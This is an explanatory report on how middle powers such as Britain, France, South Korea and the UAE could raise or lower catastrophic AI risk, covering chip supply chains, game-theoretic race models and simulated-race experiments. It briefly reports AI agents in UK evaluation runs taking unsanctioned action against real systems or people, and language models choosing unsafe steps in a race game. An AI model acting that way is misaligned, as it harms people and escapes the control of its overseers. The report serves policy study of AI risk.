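# Middle powers in frontier AI and their effect on catastrophic risk

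## What a middle power is, and the ways it could change the risk

In AI politics, a middle power is a state outside the United States and China that has no developer at the AI frontier but has influence as a market, supplier, host, tester or rule-maker. The European Union also counts as one. The frontier is the highest capability that any general-purpose AI model has reached, and the companies that train models at or near it are American or Chinese. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, France and the United Arab Emirates have no such company, but they have different mixtures of chip-making equipment, memory-chip factories, cheap electricity, large markets, government testing bodies and plans to build their own models.

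Middle powers could make a catastrophe more or less likely. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Such harm could come from misuse of AI, misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers never intended), war, or a seizure of power by whoever controls the strongest systems. It is hard to generalise about how middle powers affect these risks, because a Korean memory factory, an Emirati data centre and a British testing laboratory have little in common except being outside the two leading countries.

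### The term and its boundaries

Diplomats talked of middle powers long before AI. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) traces the classic image of a middle power to 1956, when Lester Pearson, then Canada's foreign minister, designed a United Nations peacekeeping force to get Britain and France out of the Suez Crisis. Britain and France, with their permanent seats on the UN Security Council, are great powers in that older scheme but middle powers in AI.

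Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, revived the phrase "middle power" on 20 January 2026 in a speech to the World Economic Forum at Davos. In the speech, *Davos 2026*, he declared the rules-based international order broken and told middle powers to act together, "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He spent one sentence on AI, saying Canada was working with like-minded democracies to avoid a forced choice between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the giant cloud companies. By June, specialists in Ottawa were asking for such a coalition on AI safety, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

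The term's use in AI predates the speech and owes much to Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* uses it to mean "most advanced economies that are not the US or China". A footnote to Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* gives the G20 without those two countries as a rough proxy, with the United Kingdom as first among equals.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) adapts this usage. A definition based on wealth would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers that the study found. The paper instead defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models during their development, but whose market, regional influence or laws give it some leverage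 over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate.

The choice of test considerably changes which countries count. Only eleven of the team's twenty jurisdictions belong to the G20. Leicht's proxy would add Russia and drop Taiwan, Singapore, Israel, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Leaving out Taiwan is awkward because it manufactures the chips. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a study of national AI strategies from the London policy institute Chatham House, uses ambition as its test. It counts countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how AI develops. For catastrophic risk, position looks like the most useful of these tests, because it tracks whether a government has authority over the people who train the model.

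Schwab and colleagues judged a jurisdiction's position using the threshold for a frontier model in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law. That threshold is 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, during training. They used published outside estimates to check whether any developer headquartered in the jurisdiction had reached it by 30 July 2026. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models but fall short of the threshold, so France and Canada stay on the list as boundary cases.

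The threshold of 10^26 operations is an imperfect dividing line. Mistral promotes itself as a frontier company, as Chatham House observes, even while it criticises the "religious" obsession with artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human reasoning. EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk at a threshold ten times lower, 10^25 operations. The 10^26 threshold is also fixed while the frontier advances, so a single large training run could take France out of the middle-power class without bringing Mistral level with the leaders. Ownership also affects the classification. DeepMind grew up in Britain, which counts as a middle power only because Google bought the company in 2014.

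### How a frontier model comes into being

What a country can do about frontier AI depends on its place in a long chain of production. Nvidia, an American company that owns no chip factory, does most of the chip design. Factories use light to print its circuits onto silicon discs, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, the other two large lithography firms, Nikon and Canon, have not managed to make the technology work. ASML itself relies on other companies, including a subsidiary of the German firm Carl Zeiss for optical parts.

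The next step is fabrication, the making of the chip itself. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates it, followed by Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. A new plant takes years to build and is profitable only at enormous scale, so few companies try.

A fast processor is of little use if data reach it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up the transfer by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make HBM, as does Micron of the United States. TSMC then joins processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which is called advanced packaging. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. HBM became the bottleneck after TSMC expanded its packaging capacity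 and demand for memory jumped. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027.

The finished chips go into data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections. By hosting data centres, a country can have compute, the computing power for training and running AI, on its own soil, provided it has the money, the power supply and permission to import the chips.

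In training, a developer uses a large number of these chips to process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, or weights, until it performs well. The weights are stored as a file, which someone can copy. As Schwab and colleagues stress, training establishes what a model is capable of, and every product built on it inherits those capabilities. A government that first encounters the model after training is dealing with capabilities that are already set.

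At that later stage, called deployment, the developer may keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access over the internet, or publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run and alter. Either way, each answer uses compute, so a country with access to a good model may still lack the machines to use it widely.

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that they can halt the rest. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured every layer on one index of market concentration and found that concentration is modest among models and cloud services but extreme further up the supply chain, in lithography, chip packaging and some refined minerals. On this account, the danger is losing a chokepoint input, which stops production. Even a steep rise in the input's price barely raises the cost of the final product, because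 the input makes up a small share of that cost.

### Four ways to take part

A country can build models, host compute, supply parts, or test and regulate what others build. Each gives it control over something different.

A builder decides what goes into training and when a model is ready for release. Mistral and Cohere are the familiar examples, and Japan and South Korea also support national projects. A builder can control its model and still depend on other companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points to Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

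Hosting gives a state physical and legal authority over a site. The leading case is the United Arab Emirates, which has a cluster in Abu Dhabi under Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. According to Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), the partner country's authority covers only deployment: it decides how to configure AI systems and which rules govern their use, while the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American or under American control.

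Suppliers such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea affect how much compute exists, but they don't control what customers train with it. Testers and regulators focus on the models and their developers. The UK's AI Security Institute examines models for dangerous capabilities, and the EU's AI Act places duties on developers who want to sell in Europe. Many states have several of these roles. South Korea, for example, builds models, supplies memory chips and has a binding AI law.

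Chatham House divides the field by strategy, and its concern is sovereign AI, a government programme to keep some AI capability under national control. It starts from the view that nobody, superpowers included, can be fully self-sufficient, and gives middle powers four options:

- Specialise. A country concentrates on one part of the supply chain until others cannot do without it, as the Netherlands has with ASML and Taiwan with TSMC. This takes heavy investment and a good guess about where AI is going. A foreign buyer may also carry the asset off, and Chatham House treats the DeepMind sale as a warning.
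- Align. A country commits itself to the American or the Chinese ecosystem in return for access and investment. The United Arab Emirates did this from a strong position, with capital and energy to offer. It is a bet that one superpower will stay both willing and able to provide.
- Share. Countries pool money, infrastructure and rules, and bargain as a group. The EU has gone furthest, though its members still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud services and frontier models.
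- Hedge. A country combines foreign systems from several sources with selected strengths of its own, as Japan and Singapore do. The work is technically demanding, and a government that buys from American, Chinese and European providers may end up under suspicion from all of them.

None of the four is in itself a safety strategy. A country could specialise in memory chips or in testing dangerous models, and a group of countries could share a research laboratory or a frontier training run.

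### How participation could raise the risk

The most direct way a middle power could change the risk is by joining the race to build frontier AI. Racing means developing faster, or with less care, than one would choose without rivals. If a middle power or a coalition trained frontier models, each existing developer would have one more competitor to consider when deciding whether to spend months on safety tests, and one more organisation could make the fatal mistake itself. In *Roadmap*, Leicht told middle powers to stay out of a race they could not win, but in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview Tom Reed recorded in June 2026, Leicht wants them to band together and build their own frontier models. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, describes how defence funding and sovereign AI programmes could have a similar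 effect by producing rival blocs with incompatible technology, more distrust and more exposure to bad actors.

Middle powers could also put pressure on the leaders without training frontier models. The chips, capital, electricity and factories they supply strengthen whichever side receives them, and the other side may speed up in response. Leicht describes AI as a force multiplier and allied industry as part of what it multiplies, so each superpower has a reason to compete for allies. Countries that have missed out on AI's benefits might also apply pressure out of desperation. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht imagines them restricting exports of ASML's machines, passing rules to slow AI's spread or, at the extreme, sabotaging data centres.

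Dangerous models could spread more widely if middle powers release model weights openly. The Tony Blair Institute, in *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026), urges European nations, Britain and Japan to seek influence by making open-source AI a national priority instead of building their own ChatGPT. The worry is that developers cannot recall published weights, and that people who download them can remove the safeguards. If a model can help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, anyone with suitable hardware can then get that help.

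Insecure data centres would allow a similar spread through theft. Whoever steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can use it in ways the developer blocks. Every additional site that stores the weights is another place to attack. Leicht's commentary for AI Frontiers, *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), lists fears a superpower may have about third countries: espionage, data centre breaches, and the smuggling of imported chips to states under export restrictions.

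### How participation could lower it

Safety research is the least contentious contribution. A method for detecting deception in a model, or for keeping an AI agent within its permitted bounds, is useful to every developer, whichever country pays for it. Government institutes already produce findings of this kind. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten of its own evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

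Independent testing could catch dangers that a developer has missed or has commercial reasons to play down. The United States and China might also each find a third country's institute easier to trust than the other's. But testing reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results, and almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped has the power to do so.

Supplier states could bring bargaining power to an international agreement. Any deal to limit frontier training would need a way to track AI chips, and the narrow supply chain makes this easier. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that fewer than twenty fabrication plants would need watching. A draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would begin monitoring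 with memory production, chip fabrication, packaging and EUV machines. (Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.) Much of that equipment and production is in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, so inspectors would need those governments' cooperation, and the governments could ask for something in return. Brookings, however, advises against using supply positions to apply pressure. It describes the dependence between middle powers and the United States as mutual and a reason for restraint on all sides.

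Finally, middle powers could act as a check on concentrated power. One government or company might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Countries that rent all their AI from that actor would struggle to resist it, since it could cut them off. Independent models, compute and suppliers would leave them some capacity to refuse. Bego counts less dependence on a few dominant countries and firms among the benefits of a more spread-out industry. A coalition with its own frontier model would provide such a check, but it would also add another competitor to the AI race.

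## Formal models: whether another competitor makes a race more dangerous

Since at least 2013, researchers have used game theory to study how an extra competitor in an AI race affects safety. They specify what each competitor wants and can do, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. Because the modellers choose the inputs, the resulting percentages don't show how likely a catastrophe is. The models are more useful for identifying which features of a race make a new entrant dangerous. Most of them imply that an entrant as strong as the existing competitors raises the risk. They are much less informative about an entrant that starts far behind, as middle powers usually do.

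### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

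Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The range μ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If the strongest team is fully cautious, the weakest possible team can draw level by dropping all its precautions when μ = 1, but would remain far behind when μ = 12.

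How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth se to it, so its expected gain is seε/μ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε, but only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and if that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety. Extra teams make everyone more reckless because each team is less likely to win, so its own cuts to safety are less likely to cause a disaster.

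If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends only on enmity, e, and the capability gap, Δ, between the top two teams. If the leader's safety is s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake it, and its expected payoff would also be just below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

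If capabilities are spread evenly, the expected gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). If μ = 1 and e = 1, the winner's safety equals this gap. With two teams, the winner's safety therefore averages 1/3, and the chance of disaster is 67%. With five teams, average safety falls to 1/6 and the chance of disaster rises to 83%.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster at e = 1:

| What a team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 12, two teams | μ = 12, five teams |
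|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 8% | 19% |

Extra teams make the race safer in one case, when skill largely determines who wins and teams know only their own capability. Going from two teams to five then cuts the risk from 0.9% to 0.2%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

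These averages assume that each new team's capability is drawn from the same range, so a third team has a two-in-three chance of landing among the top two. In the model, a team that everyone knows to be far behind adds no risk. If the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6, still with e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. A third team at 0.2 doesn't change the gap between the top two, so the risk stays the same, but a third team at 0.8 narrows the gap to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

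### Why larger groups drift towards unsafe development

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that developers calculate an equilibrium and instead has them imitate whoever is doing better. A race takes many rounds, with a small benefit in each and a large prize at the end. An unsafe developer works v times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of precautions, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything.

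When the prize is large and near, developers as a group earn more by all being safe if p is above 1 − 1/v. But when developers imitate one another, safe development spreads only if p is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(N × H × v), where N is the number of teams and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Between the two thresholds, in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would do better if all were safe.

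With a speed advantage of v = 1.5, as in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a laboratory version of the race, the group's threshold is 0.33 whatever the number of teams. The imitation threshold is 0.78 for two teams and 0.94 for five. At a setback risk of 0.85, two teams would drift towards safety, but by the same formula, adding a third would make them drift towards unsafe development. This is because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins and gets copied.

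This supports the worry about crowding, but the model counts only harm to the racers. The setback falls on the unsafe developer, and Han and colleagues found the same thresholds for a near prize when they spread the loss among the racers. If p is 0.3, developers in the model do better when all of them are unsafe, which would be an odd conclusion about a risk of mass death. When the prize is distant, Han and colleagues find that policy should encourage risk-taking under some conditions.

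### When a cautious entrant could help

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI is catastrophic. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms therefore brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous.

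When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but below the critical number they can also make it safer, because firms spend part of them on safety.

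An extra competitor can still help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list "cautious public entry" among the policies that improve welfare in some environments. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a government-sponsored project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and make private rivals more careful. Rivals might respond this way because, according to a related result, firms should slow down when a competitor can convincingly commit to going slowly.

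This result is the most encouraging in the literature for a middle-power laboratory, but it depends on the laboratory's priorities and on rivals believing that it holds them. A coalition that wanted its own frontier model to avoid depending on Washington or Beijing would be under pressure to catch up quickly, which would make it an ordinary entrant. A public project with no prospect of reaching the frontier also seems unlikely to provide the safer route, however careful it is.

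### Pacing, and progress that rivals can't see

Armstrong's teams and Bueno de Mesquita's firms choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. A safety line represents the state of safety research and rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm is above the line.

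Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that measures how dangerous it is to race from the safety line. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth from racing together outweighs the danger, so the firms can't sustain joint pacing, in which both keep to the safety line. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these two thresholds, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

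With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down.

A close follower does not always give the leading firm a reason to hurry. In one of the paper's examples, the leader keeps to the safety line and lets its rival catch up, and then both firms pace. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

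Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Suppose rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, after a lag L. A firm that secretly switches to top speed builds a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone can react. With g = 1/2, a six-month lag allows a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At intermediate hazards, firms keep pacing only if the lag is below a limit. Suppose the growth rates are the same, the hazard is constant above the line, and the discount rate is 3. Raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.8 then makes that limit about four times as long, because firms have more to fear from a race.

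Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, could shorten the lag by working inside the company. A middle power's AI security institute could in principle do the same if developers on both sides let it in.

The model has only two firms, so it can't show what effect a third would have. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), from two months earlier, comes closer by comparing competition with monopoly. In its model, a firm that stops cannot restart, and the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. Competing firms push the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would go if it assumed its rival's technology would not advance. This upper limit also holds for more than two firms, provided each sees immediately when another stops.

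### A calibrated race and the White House Accord

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantitatively models a race among three equal labs. It covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for making models more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability.

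When the labs race, they use half their compute for capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule instead set the same share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

Gan states that the inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until racing labs chose the 50% share. Only the 69 months and the 6% are results. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, a common rule cuts it to about 4%. If the full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no contest strength reproduces the 50% share.

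The gap between racing and the common rule comes from how each lab values delay. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points under the common rule. Impatience accounts for 0.25 of the 8.3 points. Another 0.5 comes from each of the three labs counting only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 comes from the value of getting ahead of the others.

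Adding labs strengthens the last two motives. Two labs would put 11% of their compute into research and run a 53% risk, while three would put in 50% and run a 75% risk. With four or five labs, research takes up all the compute not reserved for safety, and the risk is 81%. To isolate the change in incentives, Gan assumes that adding labs does not change the industry's total danger at a given research share. If the danger per lab is fixed instead, individual labs can slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five. However, Gan also assumes that each added lab has as much compute as the existing ones, which no middle power's lab could count on.

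One lab's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as a common rule would bring. When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with what a surviving lab is worth anyway, but speed up if the prize is small. This gives less reason to expect that rivals would follow a cautious entrant's example.

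Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research advances a frontier they all share, so each bears the full danger it adds. The labs therefore slow to the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it. In reality, labs publish late, keep some research private, and have foreign rivals who read what they publish.

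The result gives little support to the Tony Blair Institute's advice that middle powers prioritize open-source AI. Open weights from a lab behind the frontier don't take away the leaders' advantage over each other. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control, so the model also leaves out misuse that published weights could make easier.

Gan's paper also applies the model to an agreement that the US government and the industry reached two months before it appeared. President Trump signed this agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026, together with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

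- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and companies don't have to publish their audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was weighing whether to give the commitments legal force.

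In Gan's model the accord doesn't slow the race, because every lab gains as much as before from speeding up. It could still reduce the danger by getting labs to devote more compute to safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers, and this would offset part of the benefit. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

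The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that audits affect only safety work. The model doesn't include an auditor whose bad report could delay a training run, which would slow the race. Gan makes no claim about how well the audits would work. All six companies are American, so even a binding version would not cover a developer in Paris or Seoul unless its own government adopted something similar.

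### Why the models disagree about information

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Fudenberg and Koh want firms to reveal their internal progress, and in Gan's model, labs behave best when they publish everything. These results conflict less than they seem to, because competitors in each model learn different things and have different opportunities to respond.

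In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice. A leader who discovers a close rival can only respond by cutting safety, because there is no later stage at which the two could slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch what their rivals do over time. A firm that sees its rival keeping to the safety line can do the same without falling behind, and sprinting is less attractive because rivals would notice. In Gan's model, labs receive the research itself, which removes the lead they were competing for.

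Being able to see what rivals do can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, quicker detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough.

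What a testing institute should publish depends partly on whether rival labs have an understanding about pace. If they have none, a report that one lab's unreleased model is only slightly ahead of the other's could set off the corner-cutting in Armstrong's model. If they do have one, the same report could help maintain it. The leaders would also have to decide whether to trust a new national laboratory, with little experience of how it behaves under pressure.

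### From firms to states, and from equals to distant followers

Most of these models are about companies. Fudenberg and Koh mention only in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) models governments as players in a race to move first, with a loss from ruin tied to how fast they develop. Tan aims to explain why the two countries are speeding up investment while acknowledging that AGI could fail catastrophically.

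States have different payoffs from firms, which could make a race between them safer or more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their profits in a disaster, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to society. A government has more reason than a company to count its citizens' lives, but it may also fear a rival's victory far more. In Armstrong's model with full information, a gap of 0.3 allows total safety at an enmity of 0.3, a safety level of 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5, and only 0.3 at an enmity of 1. If states see superintelligence as a route to domination, their enmity is close to 1.

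Unlike firms, governments can also impose a common rule on every lab in their territory, which in Gan's model is far more effective than one lab's restraint. A new lab's location therefore matters, because a US rule would cover another American lab, but covering a French or Korean one would require a second government's agreement. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

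The bigger difficulty is that these models add competitors who are roughly equal to the existing ones, while middle powers may be far behind. Armstrong's new teams come from the same range as the old ones, Han's developers all have the same options, and Gan's labs have identical compute. How far behind the middle powers are has to be measured, but if the leaders know the gap is large, Armstrong's full-information model predicts that a middle-power lab won't affect the winner's safety. If they don't know, because a government keeps its programme secret or exaggerates its progress, they have to allow for the newcomer being close.

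A middle power could have a larger effect in this model by helping someone else. In the earlier example, the leader is at 0.9 and the runner-up at 0.6, with an enmity of 1, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If a country's chips, electricity or money add 0.2 to the runner-up's capability, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the chance rises to 90%. If they add 0.2 to the leader's capability instead, the gap grows to 0.5 and the chance falls to 50%. The number of competitors is the same in both cases. This is a weak argument for backing the leader, since the model counts only AI disasters, not what a dominant winner might do to everyone else.

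Mergers can also make a race more dangerous if they create a closer rival to the leader. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, because fewer competitors usually means less danger. In the example, two middle-power labs at 0.4 each would pose no threat to the leader. If pooling their compute and staff produced a single lab at 0.8, the race would have one fewer team but a much smaller gap at the top. Leicht's current proposal that middle powers band together to reach the frontier would have this effect if it succeeded.

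A follower could also cause a catastrophe of its own. Armstrong's model excludes this possibility by assuming that only the winning team's AI can fail. Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models also exclude it, by assuming that the danger depends only on the frontier. In the version of Gan's model where each lab poses a fixed danger, every additional lab is another possible source of disaster, even if its rivals ignore it. A follower that reached dangerous capabilities some years after the leader might be safer, because it could use the safety research done in the meantime. But it might also be less careful, and none of these models shows which is more likely.

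## Experiments and exercises: how people behave in simulated races

Game theorists have to assume how competitors behave, but other researchers have observed it by putting people, language models and government officials into simulated AI races. In the main experiment, people took risks that they should have avoided according to theory, often just after a rival had done the same. But none of these studies tests the case that matters most for middle powers, in which a weaker competitor joins a race between two strong ones. Policy exercises come closer to real politics, though many of them include only the United States, China and their companies.

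### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other. In every round, both players chose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to take a Safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an Unsafe step of 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race should last nine rounds.

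Players also earned points in each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Winners, including tied ones, then risked a setback that wiped out all their points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment group.

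These rules make it very tempting to take a small risk. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, two players who always choose Safe end with 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against an always-Safe rival wins the whole prize with a setback risk of only 10%, and can expect 99 points. The rival gets fewer than 9, and so has a strong reason to choose Unsafe too.

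From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but people were not. In their evolutionary model, at its main setting, Unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%, according to *Humans Are More Diverse*.

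Even the drop from 64% to 56% is uncertain. The researchers added the 10%-risk group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60%-risk group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the risk level makes no statistically significant difference.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. This finding is exploratory, since the researchers looked for it only after their planned comparisons had found nothing. In the preregistered regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link is less than half as strong and narrowly misses statistical significance.

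The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this effect is significant (p = 0.048) only if the regression also includes first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate points weakly the other way, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment therefore only slightly supports the fear that a lagging competitor will cut corners to catch up. Catching up is also easier in the experiment than in reality, because a player who is half a step behind can draw level with a single Unsafe step, and a lab in Paris or Seoul can't.

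Every player in the experiment had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have acted more safely with no rival or more recklessly with two.

### Language models, and races with up to five companies

*Humans Are More Diverse* gave the same game to language models and extended it to as many as five companies. The steps, the prize and the setback risk stayed the same. In each round, the companies divide 4 points in proportion to how far each moves, and a company that chooses Safe gives up 1 point for its precautions. With two companies, the payoffs are the same as before. But if five companies all choose Safe, each receives 0.8 points and gives up 1, so each loses 0.2 points per round.

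Only two models played in the larger groups, always against copies of themselves. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily as the group grew. The researchers don't attribute the changes to group size, because the payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed. They also ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

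GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84% of the time in races with three companies, compared with 50% to 58% in races with two. The increase is consistent with the theory that larger groups drift towards unsafe development, but differences in the set-up could also explain it, because the researchers ran no matched two-company version.

Models differed from one another far more than the averages for people did across risk levels:

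| Player | Unsafe choices, 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
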